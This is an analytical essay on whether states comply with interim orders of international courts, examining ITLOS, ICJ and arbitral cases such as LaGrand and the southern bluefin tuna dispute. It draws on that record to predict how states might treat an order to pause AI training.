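# Do States Obey Interim Orders of International Courts? The Record in Environmental and Resource Disputes, and What It Predicts for an Ordered Pause in AI Training

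## Interim orders and what counts as obeying one

Interim orders, also called provisional measures, are instructions that an international court gives to states to protect the parties' rights or the environment until it decides their case. On 27 August 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) issued one in a dispute over Japan's "experimental" fishing for southern bluefin tuna, which Australia and New Zealand wanted stopped. All three governments agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history, but they disagreed about whether the programme endangered it. Japan argued that the extra catch posed no further threat and that scientists needed it to judge whether the stock could recover. In the order, *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the judges admitted that they could not conclusively assess the evidence, but they told Japan to stop unless the other two states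 agreed to the programme or Japan counted the experimental catch against its ordinary quota. The tribunal had no means of enforcing the order at sea.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, also has no power to enforce its orders. It can only report a disobedient state to the Security Council, and *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* notes that this rarely happens. The orders are legally binding, but their practical effect depends on how governments respond. An order to temporarily halt the training of AI models above some agreed level of computing power or capability would put judges in much the same position as the tuna case did. The activity would already be under way, experts would disagree about the danger, and nobody could force the government to comply. How states have responded to orders about fish, rivers and oil wells is some of the closest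 evidence on how they might respond to an order to pause AI training.

### Courts that can make the orders

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute allows the court to indicate any provisional measures "which ought to be taken" to preserve either side's rights. The court first ruled on a request for such measures in 1951, in an oil dispute between Britain and Iran. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, counted requests in only two of the court's first 40 cases, up to 1970. By March 2024 the total was 60 of 164 cases.

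Most disputes about the sea go elsewhere. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) has 171 member states plus the European Union, and a state that joins consents in advance to binding settlement of many disputes. Members may name the court they prefer, but only 56 have done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Law of the Sea Disputes* (2026). If two states have not chosen the same court, the case goes to an Annex VII tribunal, a panel of usually five arbitrators that the parties set up for that one dispute.

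Setting up an arbitral panel takes time, and the fish or reef in dispute may be harmed before the panel is ready. Article 290(5) of UNCLOS therefore lets ITLOS make an interim order in a case that other judges will decide, a power that Bankes describes as unusual. The applicant (the state bringing the case) first asks the respondent (the other state) to accept the measures or to agree on a court that can rule on them. If two weeks pass without agreement, the applicant can go to ITLOS. Australia and New Zealand did this in 1999 and got their order 28 days after filing the request. Once the arbitrators are in place, they can confirm, change or cancel the order. When ITLOS or one of its special chambers is hearing the whole case, it acts under Article 290(1) instead. Côte d'Ivoire used that route in 2015, in a boundary case against Ghana.

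Some treaties provide for a court of their own. Under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides a river system between India and Pakistan, either state can start an arbitration, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague is hosting the current one. On 31 August 2026 the court formed for that arbitration made an interim order about Ratle, a hydroelectric plant that India is building upstream of Pakistan. According to the Daily Observer (2026), India may not pour concrete for the dam wall and the power intake above set levels until 90 days after a neutral expert gives a final decision, expected in July 2027, and must report on its building schedule. Finally, the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg makes interim orders that apply only to EU members and institutions, and it has backed some of them with daily fines.

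### What an applicant has to show

Judges do not hand out these orders on request. Saengkrai and Yüksel list five conditions that the ICJ now applies:

- The court must find prima facie jurisdiction, a first-look conclusion that it probably has the power to decide the case.
- The rights that the applicant wants to protect must be plausible.
- The measures it asks for must have a link to those rights.
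- There must be a risk of irreparable harm, the kind that no remedy in the final judgment could make good.
- The matter must be urgent, in the sense that the risk is real and imminent.

The ICJ added its conditions for interim orders over time. Verfassungsblog's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (2025) traces the jurisdiction test to a 1972 fisheries dispute between Iceland and two of its European neighbours, urgency and irreparable harm to a 1991 case about a Danish bridge, and plausibility to a 2009 case between Belgium and Senegal. One judge, in an opinion that the ICJ (2024) published with its refusal of an order, described the conditions as "certainly cumulative", meaning that an applicant must meet all of them.

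The plausibility requirement causes the most trouble. In some cases the ICJ has asked only whether the claimed right has a basis in law, and Belgium met that test with "a possible interpretation" of a treaty. In most recent cases the court has also asked for some evidence that the other side is violating the right. The difference matters a great deal to an applicant with only a few weeks to prepare.

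UNCLOS has its own test for interim orders. ITLOS must find urgency and prima facie jurisdiction, either its own or that of the panel that will hear the case. Under Article 290 it may then act to preserve the parties' rights or to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment". In 1999 the judges held that conserving the sea's living resources is part of protecting that environment, so the clause covered tuna. They also held that states facing an unresolved scientific question should act with "prudence and caution". Vladimir Golitsyn, then the tribunal's president, said in ITLOS's *The Contribution of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (2018) that the phrase in effect meant the precautionary approach, under which a state should guard against serious damage before the science is certain. ITLOS used the phrase again in 2001, in a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant,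 and in 2003, when Malaysia objected to Singapore's land reclamation. Scientific doubt therefore does not stop ITLOS from making an order, though a reluctant government can still argue about the science afterwards.

### Four questions about obedience

Whether a state obeyed an interim order often depends on what counts as obeying. Suppose a court orders a state to close a copper mine on a border river by 1 June, but the mine keeps working until September, when the operator runs out of money. By October the mine is closed, as the order required, but the state has been in breach for three months. The order may also have had no effect, and the case for that view would be stronger if the mine reopened when the price of copper rose the next spring. If obeying also means accepting the court's authority, the state may have failed that test too, since its government could have spent the whole summer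 denying that the court had any say over its mines.

Each of these observers has answered a different question, and any claim that a state "complied" has to make clear which one it answers:

1. Did the conduct match the order?
2. Was it on time?
3. Did the order cause it, or would it have happened anyway?
4. Did the state accept that the order bound it?

The plainest sense of obeying an order is substantive compliance, which means doing, or refraining from, what the order requires. How easily this can be checked depends a good deal on the order's text. ITLOS capped annual tuna catches at 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand (interim orders often bind the applicants too), and landing records can show whether a state stayed under its cap. But ITLOS also ordered all three to take no action that might "aggravate or extend" the dispute, and landing records cannot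 settle whether a government has done that.

Compliance is also measured against the order itself, not the applicant's request. ABlawg (2015) reports that Côte d'Ivoire asked the special chamber to make Ghana suspend all its oil exploration and production in the disputed waters. The chamber allowed existing work to continue but forbade new drilling, so a rig operating off Ghana in 2016 was not proof of disobedience. A respondent can breach an order even if its conduct is lawful in other respects. In 2024 the ICJ found that Ukraine had not proved that Russia's ban on the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, was racial discrimination. It still held that Russia had broken a 2017 interim order by keeping the ban in place.

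Courts usually require the parties to file reports as well. In the tuna case, each party had to file its first by 6 October 1999. Meeting such formal duties is procedural compliance, and a state can do this without complying with the substance of the order, for example by reporting on time while the work continues. It can also stop work and report nothing. Procedural compliance is much easier to count than substantive compliance, which is a reason to be wary of any figure that combines the two. The reports also come from the parties themselves. Since 2020 the ICJ has been able to appoint a committee of three judges to examine the information parties give it about carrying out an order, but the committee still starts from the parties' accounts.

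Timing should be assessed separately because interim orders cover the period before the final judgment. UNCLOS requires states to comply promptly. If a state drains a wetland in June and obeys the order only in September, the final judgment may have nothing left to protect, whereas starting late on a reporting duty does little damage.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the order caused the state's conduct, as the tuna case shows. Eight days before the order, Japan's representative had promised the tribunal that the 1999 experimental programme would end by 31 August. The order came on 27 August. Because Japan had already undertaken to stop, the end of the experimental fishing that week is almost no evidence of the order's effect. Japan's conduct in the next two seasons is a better test, because it had planned further programmes for 2000 and 2001 and had promised nothing about them.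 In other cases too, plans that predate the order are usually the best evidence, and obedience is more revealing when the state had to give up something it wanted. Even then, a change of government or a private deal between the parties may explain the result better than the order does.

The fourth question concerns the state's attitude to the court. India's foreign ministry calls the Indus court "illegally-constituted", and ThePrint reports India's official position that the court's orders have no effect. If the Ratle wall nonetheless stays below the set level until late 2027, that would be unacknowledged compliance, meaning conduct that matches the order, in whole or in part, from a state that denies acting because of it. Pakistan would have much of what it asked for, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the order had contributed, because a government that rejects a court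 has every reason to attribute the delay to its own engineers. Such cases still belong in the record, but they are weaker evidence than open obedience, especially about how the state would treat the next order.

### Which orders belong in the record

The record includes only interim orders that a court granted in disputes about natural resources or environmental harm. It excludes refused requests, because they leave a state with nothing to obey. The newest example of a refusal began on 13 October 2026, when Argentina asked ITLOS to halt Sea Lion, a British-authorised oil project north of the Falkland Islands, which Britain controls and Argentina claims. That same day the British government said that any measures the tribunal ordered would be binding and that the country complies with its international obligations (MercoPress, *London says it will abide by any law of the sea provisional measures*,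 2026). This was a notable advance statement from a great power, which here means a permanent member of the Security Council, but it was never tested. On 28 November the tribunal rejected Argentina's request by 18 votes to 3 (Tobin and Miller, *Argentina's bid to stop UK oil activity near Falklands rejected*, 2026). It found no prima facie jurisdiction, because the claims would have required a ruling on who owns the islands. Britain can therefore let the project go ahead without disobeying the tribunal.

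Leaving out refused requests distorts the record in two ways. First, the record understates what a court can achieve, because it omits states that change course to avoid an order. When Mexico asked the ICJ in 2024 to order protection for its embassy in Quito, Ecuador assured the court that it would protect it. The judges treated the promise as binding and refused the request because they saw no urgency left. Second, the orders that were granted may not be representative. Saengkrai and Yüksel found that since 2001, when the ICJ declared its interim orders binding, it has granted markedly fewer requests in disputes that involve neither armed hostilities nor an imminent threat to life, a group that includes most disputes over rivers and fisheries. The few orders granted in such disputes may come from the strongest cases, and states may obey more readily when the case against them is strong.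 Counts of granted orders cannot show whether this explains the rate of compliance.

The respondent must also be a state. This excludes two cases in which the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS made interim orders in 2026. Mining contractors had brought both against the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) treats them as the first contentious proceedings in the chamber's history. The cases concern natural resources, but the Authority is an international organisation with no army or voters, so its obedience is a poor guide to a government's.

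The one exception to the rule is a handful of orders from other kinds of dispute, labelled as such, which are included to show how great powers behave because they have seldom received interim orders about fish or pollution. *LaGrand*, a consular-rights case, is the obvious example, since it shows how the United States responded to an order it had not wanted. In 1999 the ICJ told the United States to take all measures to suspend the execution of a German national whom American officials had failed to inform promptly of the right to consular help.

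## The legal texts: why the orders bind and what follows a breach

The State Department forwarded the ICJ's order to the governor of Arizona without comment, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand the same day. The United States later argued that it had broken no duty because the court's interim orders were only advice. Lawyers had disagreed about this for decades because the court's Statute does not plainly require states to obey such orders. UNCLOS does require it, so a state under an ITLOS order could never make that argument. Whether ignoring an order counts as defying the law therefore depends on the date and on which text governed the order.

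### Article 290 of UNCLOS

Paragraph 1 of Article 290 applies when a court already has the whole case before it. The judges may "prescribe" whatever measures they consider appropriate, and the measures last until the final decision. Under its rules of procedure, ITLOS (2020) may depart from the applicant's request, in whole or in part, and decide which party must do what.

Paragraph 5 lets ITLOS order interim measures before an arbitral tribunal exists, but only if it finds that "the urgency of the situation so requires", words that do not appear in paragraph 1. A state may therefore be bound for months by an order from judges who will never hear its full case, although the arbitrators can later overturn it. Delaying the choice of arbitrators does not help the state, because the order stays in force until they change it.

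ITLOS can issue an interim order only if a party requests one and both sides have had a chance to be heard. Before the hearing, its president may call on the parties to act in a way that would allow an order to have some effect. This call is not an order, and a government about to finish a dredging job may not feel much bound by it.

Under paragraph 6 of Article 290, the parties "shall comply promptly with any provisional measures prescribed under this article". An order that ITLOS makes while another tribunal is being set up to hear the case is therefore as binding as one from a court that will decide the case itself. Article 296 makes a decision binding only on the parties and only for that dispute, so an order against one state's drilling does not bind a neighbour drilling in the same way. Article 298 lets a member state declare in advance that it does not accept compulsory settlement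 of certain disputes, including those about sea boundaries or military activities.

### The softer wording of Article 41

Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute gives the Court the power to "indicate", rather than "prescribe", measures that "ought to be taken". Its second paragraph requires notice of "the measures suggested" to be sent to the parties and the Security Council. *Provisional Measures by the ICJ* (2002), an article on the LaGrand case, calls "indicate" a rather weak notion and "suggested" a weaker one. The Statute has no equivalent of paragraph 6 of Article 290.

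For half a century the ICJ made these orders without ruling on whether states had to obey them, and states often disobeyed. *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001) lists orders that governments disregarded in 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993. The court nearly had to rule on the question in 1998, when Paraguay sued the United States over a death sentence, but Paraguay withdrew its case. Germany brought a very similar case the next year and pursued it.

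### The LaGrand case

The International Court of Justice's final judgment in *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001) sets out the facts. Karl and Walter LaGrand were German nationals who had lived in the United States since early childhood. In January 1982 police in Arizona arrested them over an attempted bank robbery that left the bank manager dead, and in 1984 an Arizona court sentenced both to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a treaty, required the authorities to tell the brothers without delay that they could contact the German consulate, but nobody did. The brothers learned of the right from other sources, and the consulate heard about the case from them in 1992. Federal judges then refused to consider the breach because the brothers had not raised it earlier in the state courts. American officials formally notified them of the right in December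 1998, seven weeks after the US Supreme Court had declined to review the case.

Arizona executed Karl LaGrand on 24 February 1999 and planned to execute his brother on 3 March. Germany had been slow too. Its president, chancellor and ministers wrote to American officials in January and early February, but their letters opposed the death penalty in general. Germany first raised the missing consular notice in a letter of 22 February, and it filed its case in The Hague at 7:30 p.m. on 2 March. That day Arizona's clemency board advised the governor to postpone the execution for 60 days because of the new case, and the governor refused.

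On 3 March the ICJ made its order without hearing the United States. ITLOS could not have made an order that way. Under the ICJ's order, the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to ensure that Arizona did not execute Walter LaGrand before the final decision. It was also to send the order to the governor and report on what it had done. Germany then asked the US Supreme Court to enforce the order. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, wrote to the justices that such an order "is not binding and does not furnish a basis for judicial relief". The justices dismissed Germany's request, citing its lateness and the limits of their own jurisdiction, and Arizona executed LaGrand later that day. On 8 March the American embassy told the ICJ that the order had arrived so late that "no further steps were feasible".

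Germany continued the case and asked the ICJ to declare, among other things, that the United States had broken the order itself. No one had ever directly asked the ICJ or its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, to decide that question. The ICJ gave its judgment on 27 June 2001.

### How the judges reached their answer

The judges started with the text of Article 41, whose official English and French versions differ. The French says that the measures "doivent être prises" (must be taken). The American lawyers relied on the English, which uses "indicate" rather than "order", "ought" rather than "must" and "suggested" rather than "ordered". The judges noted that the French text was the original in 1920, so the English words might carry the stronger meaning. But both versions have equal authority, so the judges based their decision on a rule from the Vienna Convention on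 the Law of Treaties. When authentic texts differ and the usual methods of interpretation do not remove the difference, the right meaning is the one that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

The judges therefore turned to the purpose of the Statute. The ICJ exists to settle disputes by binding judgments, and Article 41 is meant to stop a party from undermining the case before judgment. If states could lawfully ignore interim orders, a final judgment might come too late to protect what the case was about, as the judgment in *LaGrand* came too late to protect either brother. The judges concluded that the power to indicate measures makes sense only if the measures bind. They also cited a principle that the Permanent Court had recognised in 1939, that the parties to a case must not do anything to prejudice the execution of the coming decision.

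The drafting history gave the judges' reading less support. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes proposed that the new court should be able to "order" protective measures, an idea he borrowed from a 1914 treaty between Sweden and the United States. The drafting committee changed the verb to "indiquer" in French and "suggest" in English. Fernandes tried again in a committee of the League of Nations, without success, after its chairman observed that the court lacked the means to execute its decisions. The committee then changed "suggest" to "indicate" to match the French, but missed the second paragraph, which kept the phrase "measures suggested". In 1945 the clause passed into the present Statute without discussion. The judges said that they did not need this history, and that in any case it did not defeat their reading, because a court can have the power to make a binding order without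 the means to enforce it.

Article 94 of the UN Charter came last. Its first paragraph commits UN members to comply with "the decision" of the ICJ in any case to which they are party. The second lets the Security Council act when a state does not carry out a "judgment". If "decision" includes interim orders, the Charter confirms that they bind. If it means only final judgments, the Charter leaves the matter to Article 41. Article 94 does not prevent the orders from binding on either reading.

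The judges then asked what the United States could have done in the few hours it had. They accepted that time was very short and that the order required effort, not a guaranteed result. Even so, the State Department could have added a plea for a short delay when it forwarded the order. The Solicitor General had denied that such orders bind, although a brief to the same justices less than a year before had conceded "substantial disagreement among jurists" on the point. The governor had ignored the clemency board. The Supreme Court could have granted a brief stay to consider the legal questions, as one of its members urged. The judges counted all of this against the United States, so a federal government cannot excuse itself by blaming a state governor, although the order did not require it to use powers it did not have.

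Thirteen of the fifteen judges found that the United States had breached the order, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001). Thomas Buergenthal, the American judge, had voted to reject this part of Germany's claim as inadmissible, but once the majority admitted it, he joined them in finding a breach.

### The older view and the orders made under it

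The argument from purpose gives a good reason for a court to want its interim orders to bind, but it is not quite evidence that the states of 1920 agreed to that. Those states twice considered the word "order" and both times chose softer wording. The American lawyers argued that the concerns and sensitivities of states, not abstract logic, had shaped the Statute, so governments could well have accepted binding judgments along with a weaker interim power. The judges replied that the drafters had worried only about enforcement. That fits the chairman's remark, but it does not explain why the drafters softened only the interim clause, since final judgments were no easier to enforce and the drafters made those binding anyway.

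The American lawyers also made a weaker argument from state practice. Governments had often ignored the orders, but disobedience alone does not make a rule optional. Saengkrai and Yüksel note that the debate had gone on mostly in academic writing and much less in diplomacy. By 2001 the ICJ was also becoming an exception among international courts and tribunals. ITLOS had made its first interim order in 1998, binding under UNCLOS, and an investment tribunal had held in a case against Spain that its own interim orders were binding. The view that the ICJ's orders are optional may have had merit in 1920, but a government that relies on it now is unlikely to succeed.

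Some judges thought there had never been any real doubt that the orders were binding. *Separate opinion of Judge Koroma* states that an order granted under the Statute is binding, since there would otherwise be no purpose in making one, and that the judgment should not be read as casting doubt on the court's earlier orders.

Those earlier orders include several of the most important ones about resources and pollution, namely the 1951 order in the British–Iranian oil dispute, those of 1972 over fishing off Iceland and those of 1973 over French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Orders in other fields include those on the American hostages in Tehran (1979), a border conflict between Burkina Faso and Mali (1986), the war in Bosnia (1993) and a border conflict between Cameroon and Nigeria (1996), and the one that Paraguay obtained against the United States in 1998. The tuna order of 1999 is also older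 than *LaGrand*, but it was already clear before that judgment that the order was binding.

A refusal to obey the International Court of Justice (ICJ) before 2001 is therefore weaker evidence that a state will defy the law, because its lawyers could tell it in good faith that the order was not binding. Obedience in the same years is, if anything, stronger evidence than obedience today. A government that stopped fishing in 1972 because of an ICJ "indication" gave up its catch when it could have treated the indication as a suggestion. The Court made a similar allowance. It observed that its case law had not settled whether such orders were binding when the American officials acted, and said it would have taken this into account if Germany had asked for compensation.

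### What a breach brings

A state that breaks a binding interim order commits a wrong under international law, separate from the underlying dispute. The court can examine the breach without the respondent's further consent. In *LaGrand* the judges held that a court with jurisdiction over a case can also rule on whether a party has obeyed an order to preserve the rights in dispute.

Breaching an interim order is a separate wrong from violating the right it protects, which explains the ICJ's January 2024 ruling on Russia's ban on the Mejlis, a Crimean Tatar representative body. The court's 2017 order had told Russia not to maintain limits on the Crimean Tatars' ability to keep their representative institutions. Russia broke that order by leaving the ban in place, even though the court did not find that the ban violated the right the order protected. Few governments go to court expecting to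 lose, so if winning excused disobedience, most respondents would carry on as before.

A state bound by an interim order may have to suspend something that later proves lawful, and the suspension can be long. Almost seven years passed between the 2017 order and the judgment. If a government paused AI training for that long, its rivals would move ahead whether or not it won the case.

The penalty for disobedience has usually been much lighter. Johannes Tropper, in Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End?* (2024), explains that the ICJ has typically dealt with breaches by declaring the conduct wrongful in its final judgment, a form of redress lawyers call satisfaction. The ICJ did this for Bosnia in the genocide case, and for Costa Rica in 2015 in a dispute with Nicaragua over a border wetland, where it also declined to make Nicaragua pay Costa Rica's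 legal costs. Compensation is not out of the question. Germany had asked only for a declaration, but the judges mentioned what they would have weighed in a claim for compensation, which implies that they could have considered one. Still, on this record, a state that ignores an ICJ order could expect to pay close to nothing.

It is also unclear whether the Security Council can enforce an interim order as it can a judgment. Paragraph 2 of Article 94 allows a party to go to the Council when the other side fails to perform its obligations "under a judgment", and even then the Council acts only if it "deems necessary". An interim order is not a judgment in the ordinary sense. The judges in *LaGrand* found that "decision" in paragraph 1 could be read broadly, but they did not say the same of "judgment" in paragraph 2. The ICJ must notify the Council of each order, but this gives the Council no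 new power. The Council could still act under its general authority over peace and security. The question has little practical importance for permanent members, which can veto enforcement measures against themselves. The UNCLOS provisions for settling disputes between states over fish or marine pollution name no enforcing body.

### When an order lapses

An interim order lasts, at most, as long as the case. A final judgment on the substance ends the order, and the parties must then obey the judgment. A party can also ask for changes earlier. UNCLOS lets judges modify or revoke measures once the circumstances that justified them have changed, and ITLOS requires a written request that specifies the change. The ICJ has a comparable power under its own rules. A state that asks for a change remains bound by the order while the judges consider the request.

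An order also ends if the court later decides that it has no jurisdiction. This can happen because the judges make the order after only a preliminary look at their powers, before hearing the full argument. In 2011 the ICJ dismissed Georgia's case against Russia for lack of jurisdiction and stated that its interim order "ceases to be operative" on delivery of the judgment. The British–Iranian oil case and the French nuclear test cases ended with similar statements. Tropper, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, argues that the state was still bound until the day of the judgment, so a breach before that day remains a breach.

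Tropper found that the ICJ has never ruled on the breach of an interim order in a final decision that rejected jurisdiction, even when the applicant asked it to. A respondent with a strong objection to jurisdiction can therefore ignore an interim order and reasonably expect that no judge will ever rule on the breach. Fear of an adverse finding is thus least reliable as a deterrent in the early years of a case, particularly if the respondent has accepted very little of the court's authority.

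Whether an order survives is less clear when the court keeps only part of a case. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, in a case under the Genocide Convention. Two years later it held that it could not decide whether the invasion was lawful, since that was not a question under the convention, but it kept Ukraine's request for a finding that Ukraine itself had committed no genocide. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland and Slovenia had argued in a joint declaration that an order stays in force until the court revokes it or gives judgment on the merits. Tropper thinks it more likely that the instruction to suspend operations has lapsed, because the right it protected is no longer plausible under the convention, and that only the general instruction not to aggravate the dispute survives. The order's text supports the joint declaration, since the order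 was to run "pending the final decision in the case" and no such decision had come. Tropper's view follows better from the purpose of interim orders, the kind of argument the court accepted in *LaGrand*.

### Reporting to the court

At ITLOS the duty to report is automatic. Article 95 of its rules requires each party, including the applicant, to inform the tribunal as soon as possible about its compliance and to file an initial report on the steps it has taken or proposes to take. The tribunal may then ask for more information.

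The ICJ's rules were less detailed. From 1978, Article 78 allowed the court to request information about how its measures were being carried out, which it did in some orders but not others. The requests have since become more demanding. In 1998 the court asked the United States to inform it of the measures taken in the Paraguayan case. By 2020 it was requiring Myanmar, which The Gambia had accused of genocide against the Rohingya minority, to submit regular reports. Where the ICJ has appointed a three-judge committee to examine this material, the committee can recommend next steps to the full court.

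On 17 December 2025 the ICJ amended Article 78, and the new text took effect on 2 February 2026. The first paragraph expressly allows the court to request reports within a time limit, which mostly writes down its existing practice. The second paragraph changes more, because once the court has asked for a report, it "shall" make all or part of it public as soon as possible after hearing the parties' views, unless a party objects and the judges decide otherwise. Sabeeh Khayyat's *In the Public Eye* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) notes that the court had published such reports only once before, in the printed correspondence of the Icelandic fisheries cases. ITLOS had already posted compliance reports on its website in several recent cases.

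The ICJ used the new approach before it was formally in force. On 12 January 2026, as hearings opened in The Gambia's case, it published all twelve of Myanmar's reports and The Gambia's observations on each, almost 1,600 pages in total. Neither side had objected, so the release did not test how the judges would treat a state that wanted its reports kept secret. Khayyat points out that under a similar rule for written pleadings, the ICJ has never published a document over a party's express objection. If the judges show the same deference here, the states with the most to hide will be able to keep their reports secret.

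Publicity may also change what states write. According to a January 2026 post in the Open Legal Blog Archive, outside scrutiny could push governments towards compliance, but they would probably treat the reports as part of their litigation strategy, with the public as an extra audience. The amended rule does not expressly give the other party a right of reply, though The Gambia had one in practice. Governments might also file nothing rather than reveal sensitive information without any guarantee that the judges will respect an objection. So far states have been far more reliable about submitting reports than about obeying the orders, but they formed that habit while the reports were confidential. A report on a halt to AI training would probably have to describe data centres and the work running on them, which a government would be very reluctant to publish.

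## Case histories: states that took part in the proceedings

Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and Nigeria all argued against an interim order, lost at least in part, and then had to decide whether to comply. Four of the five orders came from ITLOS, so those four governments could not claim that the order was only advisory, as the United States did in *LaGrand*. Taking part also gave them some influence over the wording. A respondent that appears can make promises, object to particular measures and suggest milder ones, and judges often base the order on what it has offered. Such an order is easier to obey, so compliance with it is weaker evidence that interim orders constrain states.

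### Japan and the southern bluefin tuna

Australia, Japan and New Zealand manage the tuna through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which they set up under a 1993 treaty and which decides by consensus. They last agreed on quotas for 1997, then deadlocked because their scientists disagreed about how well the stock was recovering. Japan responded with experimental fishing, in which its boats would fish in places and months that the commercial fleet avoided, to find out how many tuna were there. Finding plenty would strengthen the case for larger quotas. Australia and New Zealand suspected that this was commercial fishing under another name. Japan's first programme, in 1998, took it 1,464 tonnes over its quota of 6,065 tonnes, according to Inter Press Service. The second began on 1 June 1999, according to the Japan Fisheries Association's *Southern Bluefin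 Tuna Experimental Fishing Program for 1999* (1999).

On 27 August 1999, ITLOS restored the 1997 quotas as legal limits, although Japan had argued that a quota was binding only when the commission adopted it for the year in question. Besides conditionally barring experimental fishing, the tribunal required Japan to take its 1999 experimental catch, which its boats had been landing since June, into account when calculating its annual catches for 1999 and 2000. The applicants had also asked that Japan make up for its 1998 experimental catch, but the tribunal did not order this. The judges adopted the catch limits by 18 votes to 4. Soji Yamamoto, the Japanese judge, voted against the limits and the bar on experimental fishing but for everything else, including a duty to resume negotiations without delay.

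The bar affected at most four days of Japan's fishing in 1999, because Japan had promised to finish by 31 August. According to ITLOS's record of the hearing, Japan's agent, Kazuhiko Togo, complained that the applicants had sued so late that the tribunal could hardly rule before the programme was "on the verge of ending".

The accounting rule was the expensive part of the order for Japan. Togo had told the judges that Japan was committed to "payback", meaning that it would subtract the catch from its future quotas if the experiment had made the stock decline. The judges ordered Japan to count the catch against its quota whatever the experiment showed. Andrew Serdy's *The Other Australia/Japan Dispute on Living Marine Resources* puts the 1999 experimental catch at 2,198 tonnes, more than a third of a year's quota. Serdy worked on Australia's legal team, so his account is unlikely to be generous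 where it credits Japan with complying. The applicants had valued the 1999 experimental catch at 30 to 50 million US dollars. Togo called their claims false or misleading and said that the 1998 programme had run at a substantial loss.

Japan began cutting its catch in the same season, though most of its commercial fishing for the year was over by then. In written answers to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Japan had explained that its boats fished off Tasmania until July, off the Cape until August and in the South Indian Ocean from September to December, so it could still cut only the South Indian Ocean catch. The government announced that it would take 700 tonnes off the 1999 commercial catch and carry the other 1,498 tonnes over to 2000. The fleet ended the season 11 tonnes below the reduced limit. By Serdy's account, Japan had then cut 711 tonnes and had 1,487 left to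 cut.

The commission's catch table supports these figures. A commercial catch of 5,354 tonnes (the quota less 711) plus an experimental catch of 2,198 makes 7,552, and CCSBT's *Review of SBT Fisheries* (2004) gives Japan's total for 1999 as 7,554. The match may be partly luck, because Japan used to report by fishing years that ran from March to February, as CCSBT's *Review of SBT Fisheries* (2003) notes, and the later table uses calendar years. Still, it makes a large experimental catch after August unlikely. Inter Press Service reported that the fishing had continued despite the ruling and would yield about 2,000 tonnes above quota. That is roughly the catch from the whole June-to-August programme, so the report is weak evidence that boats kept fishing after the deadline.

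Whether Japan complied in 1999 depends on how one reads the accounting rule. New Zealand's government, in Scoop's *Landmark Decision*, said that Japan "cannot take one more tonne" above its usual catch of a little over 6,000. On that reading, Japan broke the order in its first season, since it landed almost 1,500 tonnes over its quota. But the text favours Japan, because the judges knew the programme was nearly over and its catch already on board or ashore, and they would have had little reason to mention the year 2000 unless they expected Japan to carry part of the excess over to that year.

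Japan seems never to have deducted the remaining 1,487 tonnes from its quota. If the order had lasted through 2000, that deduction would have limited Japan's catch that year to 4,578 tonnes, but the commission's table shows 6,000. On 4 August 2000, the Annex VII tribunal accepted Japan's argument about how the 1993 treaty's provisions on settling disputes related to those of UNCLOS. It decided that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the interim order. The South Indian Ocean season had not yet begun, so the fleet could go on to fill its ordinary quota. Japan's 2000 catch broke the order only if its boats had already passed 4,578 tonnes by early August, and annual totals cannot show whether they had.

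The arbitrators wrote that revoking the order did not entitle the parties to disregard its effects, or the decisions they had made in conformity with it, and urged them to avoid unilateral acts. Australian ministers repeated both points in Scoop's *Southern Blue Fin Tuna Case*. But the arbitrators did not say whether Japan could reclaim the 711 tonnes it had already forgone. The governments argued over that until 2001, when they agreed that Japan would get back about half, 356 tonnes. This brought its quota for the year to 6,421 tonnes, according to Just Food's *Japan gets increased quota of endangered bluefin tuna*. Japan's commercial fleet therefore permanently lost 355 tonnes under the accounting rule, about 6 per cent of one year's quota.

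The programme planned for 2000 is stronger evidence of the order's influence, because Japan went without experimental fishing it wanted while the order was in force. The order covered the first two months of the period in which the previous year's boats had fished. Japan was still interested in May 2000, when its lawyers told the arbitrators that it would accept a limit of 1,500 tonnes on experimental fishing. Yet its total catch for 2000 was below the ordinary quota, which leaves no room for an experimental catch on top.

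However, Japan was also under other pressures not to fish experimentally. Serdy reports that the Japanese fishing industry had become reluctant to take part because it expected poor catches in the unfished areas and feared losing money. Australia had also long banned Japanese tuna boats from its ports. After the arbitrators revoked the order, Japan was free to resume, but it told the other two governments that it did not intend to fish experimentally on its own again. In November 2000 the three agreed to let independent scientists design a research programme, which the commission adopted the following April. A state that stays away from an activity after an order ends probably had reasons besides the order. In Japan's case, the litigation may have been one of them, even though Japan won.

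Japan has a good record on its reporting duties and its attitude to the tribunal. The three states met in Canberra in September 1999 and later reported to ITLOS that they had made progress on several issues, including a system for tracking trade in the fish and a plan for bringing other fishing nations into the 1993 treaty. Japan described its cut in the commercial catch as a step towards compliance with the order, while still denying that any tribunal had jurisdiction. It may also have been cautious about the vaguer instruction not to aggravate the dispute. It gave the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission the results of its first experiment but not those of its second. Serdy suggests that Japan may have wanted to respect the order, or that the second set of results may have been less helpful to its case for a larger catch.

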